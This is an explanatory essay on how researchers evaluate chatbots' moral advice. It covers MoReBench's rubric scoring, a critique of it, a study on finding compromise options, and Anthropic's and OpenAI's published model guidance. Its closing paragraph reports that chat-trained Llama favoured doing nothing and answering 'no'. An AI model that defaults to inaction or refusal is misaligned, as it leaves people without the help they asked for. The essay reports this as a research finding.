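Researchers testing a chatbot's moral advice need a way to grade it when people disagree about the right answer. *MoReBench* (2025) is a set of 1,000 dilemmas designed for grading a chatbot's reasoning instead of its verdict. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma and gave each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). Another language model checks whether a response meets each criterion. A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and avoids every negative one, and 0 if it does the opposite.

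A very short list of criteria for Ana's case might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Theory survey | Adviser's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that Ana made a promise | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Considers Ana's own health | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how the promise and her health bear on each other in this case | +3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests a workable next step | +2 | No | Yes |
| Advises her to lie to Rosa | −3 | No | No |

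The weights add up to 13, ignoring the minus sign. The survey gets 3 + 2 for what it mentions and 3 for not recommending a lie, so it scores 8 out of 13, or about 62 out of 100. The adviser's plan scores 100, but a plan to try three months at home first could also score 100 if it came with an equally good explanation.

The real criteria are similar. About 39% of them concern whether a response identifies the relevant considerations, which a theory survey can often do. Another 24% concern how it combines them, and 16% concern whether it helps the person work out what to do, which can include an actionable recommendation. So the benchmark partly rewards reaching a conclusion, but it doesn't favor a particular one. To check this, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1.

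A high score doesn't show that anyone received good advice, though. The main results come from the models' "thinking traces," the working they generate before they answer, but Ana would read only the answer. In a smaller part of the benchmark, models had to reason within a single theory, and they did better with some theories, particularly Kant's and Jeremy Bentham's act utilitarianism. If Ana asked a chatbot for a survey of theories, the quality might therefore vary between paragraphs in ways she couldn't detect.

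Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. When they asked three leading models to write criteria, as the philosophers had done, the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' lists. The same models scored only 68 to 72 when they wrote an ordinary answer. Zhu and Lazar also argue that 44% of the philosophers' lists break the benchmark's own rule about how general the criteria should be. Rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

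Zhu and Lazar have shown fairly convincingly that models can identify more considerations than they mention. They accept that organizing considerations into a sound answer is a separate task, and even very small models could produce a good list while writing much weaker answers. But a good list is what many defenders of theory surveys want the surveys to provide. Ana could ask a chatbot "What might I have overlooked?" and be reminded of her patients, her back and her brother, without reading about Kant first.

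### Looking for a third option

Ana's best option was neither of the two she started with. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at whether models can find options like that. They collected 307 dilemmas with two options each, about half based on film plots and the rest about decisions an AI system might face. They added two more options to each dilemma. One was a compromise that kept something important from both sides, and the other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in a person nobody had considered.

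Ana could compromise by cutting her hours and paying for a night carer, or she could reframe the decision by asking who will be with Rosa instead of where Rosa will live.

When people could choose from all four options, they picked one of the new ones about 60% of the time. Choi and colleagues also compared alternatives written by graduate students and graduates with those written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5. Evaluators generally preferred the models' alternatives, although these tended to be less practical.

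Practicality matters a lot to someone who has to carry the plan out. A chatbot can suggest that a relative might pay for help, but Ana would have to tell it that Luis has the money. The researchers also explicitly asked the models for a compromise and a reframing, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot would offer either to someone who only asked it to choose between two options. Ana would be wise to ask for other options.

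### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Two of the largest developers have published documents describing how their chatbots should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic puts ethical practice ahead of ethical theorizing. It wants Claude to be sensitive to many kinds of consideration and to weigh them sensibly in a real situation, which is much closer to what Ana's adviser did than to the textbook's approach. It also asks Claude not to be deliberately vague, though Claude may openly decline to give an opinion.

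In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models not to flatter people or change position just to agree with them, and to act more like a sounding board. It also wants them to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the main perspectives on contested questions fairly. That is sensible when a voter asks about euthanasia laws. But if a model treated Ana's question the same way, she might get something like a survey of theories, even though her mother's move is not a public controversy.

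A company can't guarantee that a model will behave as its documents describe. In their last experiment, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after chatbot training. The strong preference for doing nothing and the habit of answering "no" appeared only in the version that Meta had trained to be a good chatbot.
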